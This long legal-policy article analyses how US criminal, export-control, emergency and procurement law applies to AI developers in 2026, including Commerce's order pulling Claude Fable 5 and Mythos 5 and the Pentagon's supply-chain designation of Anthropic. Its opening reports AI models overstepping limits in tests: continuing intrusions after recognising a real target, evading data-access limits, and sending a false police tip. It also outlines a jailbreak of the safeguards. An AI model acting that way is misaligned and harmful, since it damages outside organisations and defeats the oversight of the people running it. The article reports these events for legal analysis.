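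Anthropic would have a good defence to a hacking charge over these cases, because it would be hard to show that anyone at the company had meant a particular run to reach a real company, or had been practically certain that it would. Its instructions told the models that the exercise was a simulation without internet access, and Anthropic did not know this was wrong. Of the 141,006 test runs it reviewed, six were involved in the break-ins.

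The models' behaviour is harder to excuse. In all four runs against one organisation, Claude Opus 4.7 eventually recognised that its target was real, but this did not make it stop. A human tester who carried on after realising this would have a serious legal problem. In September Anthropic called the actions misaligned, meaning that the models had acted against the company's intentions, though it thought the problem was narrow. When Anthropic edited a record of one incident to make it clearer that the exercise was not a simulation, Claude Mythos 5 still took offensive action. If something similar happens again, a prosecutor could use this finding as evidence that Anthropic knew the risk.

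Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, covered less serious cases, in which Claude acted on outside websites in ways the company did not intend, such as submitting a sensitive form or getting around a limit on access to data. Federal, state and local agencies ran some of the sites. Anthropic briefed the White House, notified each agency and assessed the real-world impact as minimal. It did not name the organisations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Without the names, outsiders cannot judge whether any of the actions might have broken the law.

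The Philadelphia police did speak publicly. On 18 July, a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, was trying out tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a police website. Anthropic told the police on 7 October, almost twelve weeks later. According to the Associated Press' *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police found the tip in the site's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to them. In a statement, they reminded technology companies that unsolved cases involve "real victims, grieving families" and told them to prevent such submissions.

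The hacking law hardly applies to the tip, because anyone may fill in that form. Pennsylvania's false-reports law makes it a crime to pretend to give the police information about an offence when you know you have none. Prosecutors would need a person who knew the tip was false when the model sent it, and from what Anthropic disclosed, no employee did.

State officials reacted faster than federal ones to the Hugging Face break-in, mostly with civil powers. Alabama's attorney general demanded information from OpenAI under consumer protection law (Kanchwala, *OpenAI Under Investigation Over Hugging Face Hack Tied To Cybersecurity Test*). In early August, 15 state attorneys general told the company to preserve its records (Stan, 2026, *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack*). In Congress, Republican Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry in September and called the decisions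 of OpenAI's leaders "reckless" (Kapko, 2026, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*).

California sued OpenAI on 16 November. Attorney General Rob Bonta called the company a public nuisance, which in state law means something that harms or endangers the community. He asked a judge to order changes to its business practices and make it give up profits from the risky ones (Boone 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He also accused OpenAI of stonewalling state investigations (Johnson 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). OpenAI replied that every major AI lab faces the same challenge, and that it has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. Bonta does not have to prove that anyone at OpenAI meant to hack Hugging Face, so he may be able to win changes that a federal prosecutor could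 not.

### Is existing criminal law enough?

Attorney General Todd Blanche thinks the Justice Department should not regulate AI but will investigate anyone associated with it who breaks criminal law. There is a good case for this approach. The hacking law already covers people who deliberately use a model to attack others, and it will still apply as the technology changes. Security researchers have long complained that the law is too broad, and a new crime of accidental hacking could apply to them as well as to large AI companies. Prosecution might also discourage companies from disclosing incidents. Anthropic's victims had not detected the break-ins, so the company could have kept quiet, and its lawyers might have advised it to do so if publishing meant admitting to a crime.

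Prosecutors can usually use criminal law only after the harm has happened. Claude had entered a real organisation's systems by April, and nobody outside Anthropic could have investigated before the company reviewed its records in July. An arrest at that point could not have undone the break-in. Prosecutors can bring attempt and conspiracy charges earlier, but those also require intent. In *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?*, Sokhansanj (2026) argued that hacking law assumes a human intended the break-in, and that Congress may need to act. Some lawmakers want to make developers liable for acts they did not intend.

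Jack Nelson, a lawyer and security chief at the software company Ivanti, suggested to Tucker that AI developers might be like someone who keeps a tiger in an unlocked cage. In most states, a tiger's owner has to pay for the injuries it causes, even if the owner was careful. But that is a rule of civil law, and it works because the owner knows in advance who will pay. Many places also require a permit to keep a tiger, whereas federal law requires none to build a frontier model.

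## Can export controls force an AI model off the market?

The Commerce Department forced Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 off the market on 12 June 2026, and the public version did not return until 1 July. The department had no power to ban an AI model, but it told Anthropic that no foreigner could use either one without a licence. Anthropic had no quick way to tell foreigners from Americans, so it shut both models down for everyone. The order's legality is doubtful, and no court has ruled on it.

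### The letter

Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company said that both use the same underlying model, which it considered better than any other at finding and exploiting software flaws. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive work. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests.

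Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on Friday 12 June. The company had about 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firms HSF Kramer (*License to Model*, 2026) and Spencer Fane (*Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty*, 2026). By midnight it had disabled both models worldwide, according to the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. Anthropic's other models stayed online.

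The Commerce Department did not publish the letter. The public learned of it that evening, when Anthropic described the order and complained that it contained no specific details of the security concern (Anthropic, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026). The next day a US official confirmed that Commerce had sent it (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). Bloomberg obtained a copy and published the text on 16 June.

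The letter's text confirmed Anthropic's description. Lutnick required a licence "until further notice" and threatened criminal and civil penalties, but gave no reason for the restrictions (News Times, *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), reprinting Bloomberg). The criminal penalties can reach 20 years in prison (Business Law Today (2026)).

### What triggered it

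Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and rents it computing power, had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards (a jailbreak). They used it to get the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then raised concerns with the White House, according to a Wall Street Journal report described in Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*.

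Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control office (BIS), would neither confirm nor deny the Journal's report when a House committee questioned him in July. He said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks (S&P Global (2026)). He added that CAISI, another part of the department, assesses models.

Officials and Anthropic disagree about how serious the jailbreak was and how the company responded. One official told Axios that the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. The official wanted the model locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, perhaps for a few weeks (Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*). David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said the government had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model,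 and the company had refused. He compared the result of the jailbreak to a working cyber weapon (summarised in Alan Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026).

Anthropic replied that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. Anthropic later tested other models on the same tasks and found that many less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. Every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration code. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking Lutnick to lift the restrictions (HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*).

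Anthropic ran those tests itself and had a lot of money at stake, but it named the models it had compared, while the government published no tests. Officials did have one good argument for acting quickly, which was that on a Friday afternoon they could not know whether the technique would also unlock the model's more dangerous abilities. That uncertainty could justify a pause of a few days more easily than one of almost three weeks.

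### How the models came back

Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce Department officials on 15 June, and intense daily talks followed, according to people close to the talks cited in Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. The company trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks more of programmers' harmless requests. Anthropic reported that CAISI's researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that is right, the department's own testers disagreed with the order's supposed justification, which was that the safeguards were weak.

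On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, this time to Anthropic's chief compute officer, Tom Brown, and reporters again saw a copy. The letter removed the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for organisations on an attached list, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The list covered more than 100 companies and government agencies, according to Business Law Today. Lutnick reserved the right to change it "at any time", and Fable 5 stayed under the original order (Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026)).

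He withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June and announced it on X (Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Fable 5 was available again the next day. In exchange for the withdrawal, Anthropic had promised to look for security risks and fix them, to work with the government on standards for this and later releases, and to report malicious activity. Spencer Fane's lawyers pointed out that the department kept the right to bring the licence requirement back if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises. The letter set no criteria for doing so, and Anthropic got no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal.

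### The powers Commerce used

Lutnick relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which gives the President broad power over exports of civilian goods with military uses. The Act has no end date, unlike earlier export statutes, which expired unless Congress renewed them (Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act*). The Commerce Department applies it through the Export Administration Regulations. The Act covers goods, software and "technology", which includes information necessary to develop, produce or use an item.

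The letter required a licence for several kinds of transfer:

- **Export:** sending the model out of the United States, for example by copying it to a server in London.
- **Re-export:** sending it on from one foreign country to another.
- **In-country transfer:** giving it to a new user, or putting it to a new use, within the same foreign country.
- **Deemed export:** releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. The law treats this as an export to that person's home country, even if nothing leaves the building.

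The U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense* (2021) defines a "foreign person" as anyone who is not a citizen, a permanent resident or a protected person such as a refugee. A German engineer at Anthropic with a green card could therefore keep working on Fable 5, but a German colleague on a temporary work visa could not.

Most export controls appear in a public list of items. BIS can also privately send one company an "is informed" letter, telling it that it now needs a licence for a particular export. In a typical case described in Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, Commerce might warn an American maker of chip equipment that a Chinese customer may be involved in a weapons programme. The government does not publish the letters, but it often follows them with broader public restrictions.

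Keeping the letter private makes sense in that situation, because publishing it would warn the customer. A letter is also fast, since BIS does not have to propose a rule and wait for comments. Another part of the Act protects information from licence applications, which can include trade secrets. But the company that receives a letter may well announce it. Nvidia did in August 2022, when BIS restricted sales of its AI chips to China, and general rules followed that October. In Anthropic's case, customers worldwide noticed within hours, so keeping the letter private mainly hid the government's reasons.

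The letter cited two legal grounds, which the law firm Mayer Brown described in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One is a clause on emerging technologies, 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), which lets Commerce impose "interim controls". The clause gives the example of informing a person that a licence is required, which is what Lutnick did.

However, the clause covers only technology that the government has identified as essential to national security through a process described earlier in the same section (U.S. Code, *Title 50—War and National Defense*). That process involves the Departments of Defense, Energy and State and must include a public comment period. Four House members, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether he had followed it (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026)). Kessler later testified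 that there had been no interagency review and that an "is informed" letter does not need one.

The government could answer that an interim control is useful only if officials can impose it before a long process ends. It could also point out that in 2018 BIS invited public comments on a list of emerging technologies that included AI, though that inquiry was very general and came years before either model existed. The critics have the better reading of the text, because the clause refers to technology that officials have already identified.

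The other ground is a rule on foreign military intelligence, 15 C.F.R. 744.22. BIS can require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military-intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. A model that can break into networks would interest those services, and Mayer Brown's lawyers accepted that this concern had some factual basis. But they found no precedent for using the rule against every foreign person. The users who lost access included the British government's AI Security Institute, which was testing the models (The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026)).

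### Is an answer from a chatbot an export?

Even if Commerce followed the right procedure and can control an AI model, it would have to show that a foreigner who types a question and reads the answer has received an export. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, distinguished three things the government might be trying to control: the model's weights, its answers and access to the running model.

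The weights are the billions of numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run a copy. They fit export law best because they are the technology itself. The Biden administration put the weights of some advanced models on the control list in January 2025, but the Trump administration announced four months later that it would rescind that rule. If Commerce can still control weights by letter, it can probably stop Anthropic from showing them to an engineer on a work visa.

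Ordinary customers never receive the weights, which stay on the company's servers. For customers inside the United States, Commerce has to show a "release" of technology or source code. The regulations define a release as an inspection that reveals either of these, or a spoken or written exchange of them. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, argues that calling a prompt and its answer a release is a considerable stretch, because the customer sees none of the model's inner workings. All three comparisons in the existing rules favour this view.

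The closest comparison is cloud computing, in which customers use software on someone else's machines. BIS issued advisory opinions on it in 2009, 2011 and 2014, and companies have relied on them since. According to Mayer Brown, the opinions establish that using software remotely is not an export if the customer gets no technology or source code. All three opinions were still on the BIS website in June 2026.

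The regulations also distinguish source code, which people can read, from object code, which computers run. Giving object code to a foreigner in the United States is not a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it. A Fable 5 customer gets even less, because the program never reaches the customer's computer.

Finally, BIS explained in a 2016 rule that theoretical or potential access to technology is not a release, which happens only when someone actually reveals the technology. So there seems to be no release when a foreign customer could extract technology from Fable 5 but has not done so.

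The government's best reply is that access to a model might slowly transfer the technology, because users can train an imitation on the model's answers, a process called distillation. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese companies of copying its models' abilities this way. The Harvard Law Review essay answers that reverse-engineering object code is also slow and difficult, and the rules still allow people to share object code. The comparison is good, but it might not protect a customer whom Anthropic had caught distilling the model.

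In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS control foreigners' remote use of restricted American technology. Rozenshtein and Mayer Brown both take the bill as a sign that BIS lacks this power now. The three advisory opinions are stronger evidence, because a bill that has not become law is weak evidence of what an older statute means.

Rozenshtein suggested a narrower theory based on the model's answers. If a foreign hacker got Fable 5 to explain how to build a hacking tool that export rules already cover, the explanation might itself be "technology", because it would be information necessary to develop a controlled item. The hacker would also plainly have received it. The Harvard Law Review essay replies that Lutnick's letter named the models, not particular answers, and did not identify any controlled item that the answers would help someone build.

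Another problem with the theory is that most of the model's answers have nothing to do with hacking. Commerce could justify blocking every foreign user only by showing that Anthropic's safeguards could not stop the dangerous answers. The legal argument therefore depends on how serious the Amazon jailbreak was, and the government has not published its evidence on that.

Rozenshtein and the Harvard Law Review essay disagree less than their wording suggests. He called the government's authority "plausible", while the essay concludes that its legal basis was "novel and uncertain". But Rozenshtein was writing before the letter's text came out, and he meant that export law gave the government at least a serious argument. He too thought it "far from clear" that remote use of a model is an export. Based on what is public, Commerce had a fairly strong case for keeping the weights from foreign engineers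 and a weak one for cutting off ordinary customers.

The essay also suggests a possible defence for Anthropic, which is that the regulations do not cover software a company has published widely. This defence looks weak, because anyone could use Fable 5 but nobody outside Anthropic could get a copy of it.

Commerce had a more public option. Mayer Brown's lawyers noted that BIS could put models above some technical threshold into 0Y521, a temporary category of the control list. Other developers would then at least have known which abilities worried the government.

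### The customer who sued

Anthropic publicly disagreed with the order but obeyed it and did not challenge it in court. One of its customers, Legion LegalTech, sued the government in federal court in Washington on 23 June, claiming "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm and asking the judge to cancel the order. Legion, based in San Jose, California, makes software that helps lawyers draft documents and manage cases. It had built its product on Anthropic's models, and some of its programmers are Canadians who work from Canada.

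Legion said it had a contractual right to use Fable 5 and that the order went beyond the Export Control Reform Act (MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026)). Its lawsuit would have faced a serious obstacle in 50 U.S.C. 4821 (the U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure*), which exempts most decisions under the Act from the Administrative Procedure Act, the 1946 statute that is the usual basis for suing a federal agency. That statute requires agencies to invite comments on most new rules and lets courts strike down decisions that are arbitrary or exceed the agency's powers. Under the text of section 4821, neither protection applies to export controls.

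A company can still argue in court that an order violates the Constitution, for instance by restricting speech. It can also argue that the agency acted wholly outside its powers. In *Dart v. United States* (1988), a federal appeals court heard such a claim under an older export law, even though that law made the Commerce Department's decision final, and the exporter won. The Supreme Court made these claims harder to win in *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), holding that the agency must have gone entirely beyond its powers and broken a specific prohibition in a statute.

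Legion may have been able to point to such a prohibition. The interim-controls clause forbids Commerce to use it on anything that IEEPA, the emergency-powers statute, lists as protected, including "informational materials". Legion argued that Fable 5 fell into this category. Government lawyers would probably have answered that a model is a tool, unlike a book or a film. Even if Legion had won, Commerce could have used the military-intelligence rule instead.

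The court never decided any of this. Legion dropped the case after access returned, its lawyers reported on 31 July in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). With the order gone, a judge had nothing left to cancel. A developer could still get a ruling on what "release" means by defying a future order and defending itself against the charges, but few executives would risk prison to get one.

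### What export controls cannot reach

Training a model is not an export, so an American company needs no licence to train one, however powerful, if only citizens and permanent residents work with the technology. An order can still slow the work by barring other staff from it. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI*, noted that up to 70% of technical staff at leading laboratories are foreign-born, and concluded that a ban would exclude most of their engineers. This conclusion is probably overstated, because many people born abroad are now citizens or permanent residents. But as Rozenshtein warned, a company might lose some of the people it needs to fix the problem that worried the government.

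The order also left Americans free to use both models. They lost access only because Anthropic could not check nationality in time. R Street pointed out that AI companies typically ask new users for little more than an email address, and that people can easily disguise their location. Transformer argued that the government knew this and used export law to get the general ban it wanted. If so, the method may not work as well again, because an AI company that checked identity documents, as banks routinely do, could keep its American customers during the next order. Export law would do almost nothing to keep the model from any criminals among them, since it restricts Americans only in a few cases, such as helping a foreign military intelligence service.

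Commerce also cannot recall weights that a developer has already published. The regulations generally exempt published software, and people may have copied the weights to computers all over the world. Congress acknowledged in the 2018 Act that American controls work less well when buyers can easily get the same thing from another country. On 13 June, the day after the order, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, a model that anyone could download and run.

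## What do emergency and procurement powers add?

Emergency and procurement laws give the government three more ways to pressure an AI developer, but none of them applies simply because a model is dangerous. The government can use the Defense Production Act only when it needs something for national defence, and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) only when there is a threat from abroad. A supply-chain risk designation lets the government exclude a supplier from its contracts on security grounds, so it mainly hurts companies that want government business. In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic, but instead designated the company a supply-chain risk under two statutes. A court in California struck down one designation in August, and an appeals court in Washington upheld the other in September.

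### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War. The original Act also let the government requisition private property, but Congress allowed that power to expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a group that monitors federal spending. The President therefore cannot use the Act to seize an AI company's computers or take a copy of its model.

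The president can still issue priority orders, which make a company accept a government contract and fill it before its other work. He only has to consider the order "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense". He can also allocate goods, that is, decide who gets them. Before controlling a civilian market in this way, he must find that the material is scarce and essential to defence, and that the government cannot otherwise meet its needs without seriously disrupting civilian supply. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) sets out these conditions. Wilful disobedience is a crime punishable by up to a year in prison.

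The Act helps the government obtain things, so it is a poor tool for stopping them. A priority order could put the NSA first in line for a new model, but other customers would still get it. An allocation order might do more, because Commerce Department rules allow it to require a company to stop or reduce production. But officials would have to show a shortage, and a finished model is hardly scarce because its developer can copy it almost for free. The computing power to run it may be scarce, and the government could perhaps reserve a data centre for military work. It would have to justify that by its own need for the machines, not by its concerns about the model.

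The power to demand information is more useful for AI safety. Section 705 of the Defense Production Act lets the President require reports, issue subpoenas and inspect a company's records when he needs information to administer the Act. The Commerce Department has long used it to survey defence suppliers. The government must normally keep the answers confidential if the company asks.

President Biden applied this power to AI in Executive Order 14110 of October 2023. Companies had to report on any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, more than any developer was then known to have used. They had to describe the training, explain how they protected the model's weights and hand over the results of safety tests. In September 2024 BIS proposed a rule that would have required these reports every quarter. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before BIS had finished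 the rule.

Critics had argued that Congress meant section 705 for studying the defence industry, not for supervising products that mostly civilians use. No court ruled on the question. The section's broad wording helps the government, and a future President could try the same thing. But a reporting duty would not delay a release, so a company could report that its model can break into banks and start selling it the next day.

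Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth warned Anthropic's leaders at a meeting on 24 February 2026 that he might invoke the Act to make the company supply its Claude models without restrictions on how the military used them, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Pentagon never invoked it, and the legal argument would have been close. Commerce's rules let a company reject a priority order for something it does not supply, or from a buyer who will not meet its usual terms of sale. Anthropic could have argued that its limits on use were such terms. The Pentagon could have replied that the rule is about matters like price and payment, and that it wanted a service Anthropic already sold. Anthropic's case would have been much stronger if the Pentagon had asked it to retrain the model.

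Congress has to keep renewing the Act, and it lapsed in October and November 2025. During a lapse, agencies cannot issue new priority-rated contracts, according to the law firm Haynes Boone. A few provisions never expire, but the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) does not list priority orders or section 705 among them. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), drafted for a stopgap budget law that Trump signed on 2 September, moved the latest expiry date from 30 September 2026 to 11 December.

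Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) reported that the Energy Department was still using the Act in October, when it announced $42 million for a gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York. So the Act was in force in early December, but it would expire within days unless Congress acted again.

A House bill would renew the Defense Production Act until 2031 and allow priority orders only in a declared national emergency, a natural disaster or a public health emergency. A committee approved the bill 41–0 in April. The new condition might not limit a President much, because dozens of declared national emergencies are already in force.

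### Emergency economic powers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which Congress passed in 1977, is the basis for most American economic sanctions. To use it, the President must declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or largely from outside the United States. The President can then block or prohibit transactions involving property in which a foreign country or person has an interest. The Treasury Department enforces most of these sanctions, and violating them can be a serious crime.

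If Russian hackers were renting access to an American model, the President could use IEEPA to forbid the developer to serve them. The Harvard Law Review essay on the Fable 5 order notes that sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services. But IEEPA gives the President no obvious way to stop an American company from selling its own model to Americans. Government lawyers might argue that IEEPA reaches AI companies with foreign investors, because those investors have an "interest" in the company's property. On that theory, though, the President could control almost any large American company in an emergency, and a court would probably want clearer words from Congress.

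IEEPA also has an exception for information, the 1988 Berman Amendment, which forbids the President to use the Act to regulate, even indirectly, trade in "informational materials" such as books, films and news reports. In 2020 two federal judges relied partly on this exception when they blocked Trump's attempt to ban TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app. Congress later passed a separate law against the app, and the Supreme Court upheld it in January 2025.

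A chatbot's answers are information, so a developer could raise the same objection. But the Treasury's rules protect only material that already exists at the time of the transaction, and a chatbot generates its answer after the customer asks. The exception may therefore protect a published file of model weights better than a running chatbot, although the file could be far more dangerous.

In 2019 Trump used IEEPA to issue Executive Order 13873, which lets the Commerce Department block deals in information technology from "foreign adversaries". The department's list of adversaries includes China and Russia. It first banned a company's products under these rules in June 2024, when it stopped the Russian firm Kaspersky from selling antivirus software in the United States. The department might use the rules against a Chinese chatbot, but they are a bad fit for American models because, as the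 Harvard Law Review essay points out, the order was designed for imports.

The Supreme Court made inventive uses of IEEPA riskier on 20 February 2026, when it held in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* that the President's power under the Act to "regulate" importation does not authorise any tariffs. Trump had relied on that wording to impose tariffs. The Court said he claimed the power to set tariffs "of unlimited amount and duration, on any product from any country" (quoted in *Trade Regulation by Emergency*, The Regulatory Review, 2026).

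That ruling does not threaten ordinary sanctions, because the Act expressly lets the President block and prohibit transactions. It would matter more if he argued that the power to "regulate" foreign transactions let him set safety standards for AI models or charge developers for permission to release them, because he would be claiming a large new power on the basis of a general word, as he did with tariffs.

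### Supply-chain risk designations

Two statutes let the Pentagon exclude a risky supplier. Congress passed the first, now 10 U.S.C. 3252, in 2011, after a foreign intelligence service used malicious software on a USB drive to get into classified military networks, according to the legal website Lawfare. It applies to the Defense Department's purchases for national security systems. To exclude a supplier, the Secretary must find both that there is a risk "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert such a system and that he has no less intrusive way to deal with that risk. He can withhold his reasons from the supplier.

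The second statute, 41 U.S.C. 4713, is part of a 2018 law on supply-chain security and covers civilian agencies as well as the military. Its definition of a risk refers to "any person" instead of an adversary. The agency must normally give the supplier notice and a chance to respond before excluding it, but can act first in an urgent case. The supplier then has 60 days to ask the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, to review the decision. *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026) explains the procedure.

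Neither statute lets officials order a supplier to change its product, and a company that never sells to the government can mostly ignore them. Lawfare found only one publicly reported case of their use before 2026.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years. The terms allowed the military to use Claude in many ways that ordinary customers could not, including for offensive hacking, but prohibited its use for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

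In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on a new military AI platform. The Pentagon wanted a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in emails to Under Secretary Emil Michael that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous killing. He also thought existing law had not anticipated what AI could do with data about Americans. The Pentagon answered that the law should set the limits on military operations, and that no supplier should have a veto.

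At the meeting on 24 February, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable. He then gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the new terms. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

Trump acted before the deadline, posting at 3:47 p.m. on the 27th that every federal agency must stop using Anthropic's technology and calling Anthropic a "radical left, woke company". Hegseth announced that no military contractor, supplier or partner could have "any commercial activity" with Anthropic, according to Venable's *Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Declaration Raises Federal Contractor Concerns* (2026). A company that made boots for the army and used Claude to answer its email would apparently have had to give up either Claude or its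 army business.

The Pentagon then issued formal designations under both statutes, dated 3 March. It cancelled its contracts with Anthropic and began removing Claude from its systems, but required the company to keep supplying it for up to six months. Anthropic sued on 9 March and had to use two courts because the statutes have different rules on judicial review.

### The California ruling

In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the section 3252 designation and the wider bans in March, then struck them down on 27 August. She held that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its speech, and had denied the company a fair process. She also found that Hegseth had exceeded his authority under section 3252 by trying to stop contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic.

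By then, government lawyers had backed away from the claim that Anthropic could access Claude through a back door after the military had installed it. The government's justification, a four-page memorandum by Michael, had relied heavily on that claim. The lawyers also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model, meaning one whose workings nobody fully understands. During the case, they had said that contractors could still use Claude in work for other customers, and even to write software for military systems. The law firm Wiley listed these concessions in *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*.

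The government's remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic because the company had become increasingly hostile in the press. Lin saw this as an admission that the government was punishing criticism. She also thought officials had not behaved as if they feared sabotage. Days before the ban, Hegseth had proposed to treat Claude as essential to national security. Just after the ban, the Pentagon was still negotiating and told Anthropic that "we are very close here". She accepted that the Pentagon could choose another supplier, but not that it could try to cripple Anthropic.

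Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, defended the Pentagon in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026). He agreed that judges must be able to review national security claims, but thought Lin had underestimated the uncertainty commanders face when a supplier keeps control over lawful military uses of a tool they depend on. That uncertainty is a good reason to end a contract, but it does not explain why other military suppliers should stop using Claude for unrelated tasks such as email.

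### The appeals court ruling

The D.C. Circuit was more sympathetic to the government from the start. On 8 April it refused to suspend the section 4713 designation while it considered the case. It found that financial harm to one company was less serious than having judges manage the supply of "vital AI technology during an active military conflict". Anthropic had shown that it might lose hundreds of millions or billions of dollars in contracts, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

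On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating Claude as a security risk. Restrictions that Anthropic builds into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The two sides had also argued about whether the contract allowed Claude's use in a military operation then under way abroad. The majority answered the free-speech claim by saying that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not because of its political views (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). It also found that Anthropic had received prompt notice and a fair chance to respond.

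Judge Karen Henderson dissented. At the May hearing, she had said she saw no evidence of malice and called the designation "a spectacular overreach", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Katsas had been more worried about the future, pointing out that AI in three months would be "totally different from the AI of today", so a clean record with the current model might prove little about the next one.

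The two rulings are legally compatible because they concern different statutes. Section 3252 requires an adversary, and it is hard to see Anthropic as one. Section 4713 is worded more broadly, which gave Katsas more latitude. But the judges also saw the facts differently. Lin found that the limits on the government version of Claude were only contractual promises, which Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing. In her account, one agency had requests refused in 2025 because it was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked quickly to fix the problem. The appeals court gave much more weight to the fact that Claude had refused government requests at all.

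Good evidence supports both explanations of the Pentagon's motive. The dispute about contract terms was real and began months before Trump's post. But if the Pentagon had only wanted a supplier more willing to accept its terms, it could have switched, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help with that. The case that it was retaliating is therefore stronger for the ban on all commercial dealings than for a decision to keep Claude out of military systems.

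On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, preferably with all its active judges. It argued that the decision gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of hostility (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). It also said the Pentagon had skipped the notice that the statute requires. On 20 November Morse predicted that the full court would agree to hear the case, because it had reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). Until it does, the designation remains in force and bars the military and its contractors from using Claude in the work it covers.

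### Do these powers add up to control over AI developers?

| Power | Who holds it | What triggers it | What it can require | Where it stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priority and allocation orders (Defense Production Act) | The President, through agencies | A national defence need; for control of a civilian market, also scarcity | Filling government orders first; sharing out scarce goods | Built for obtaining products, not for banning dangerous ones |
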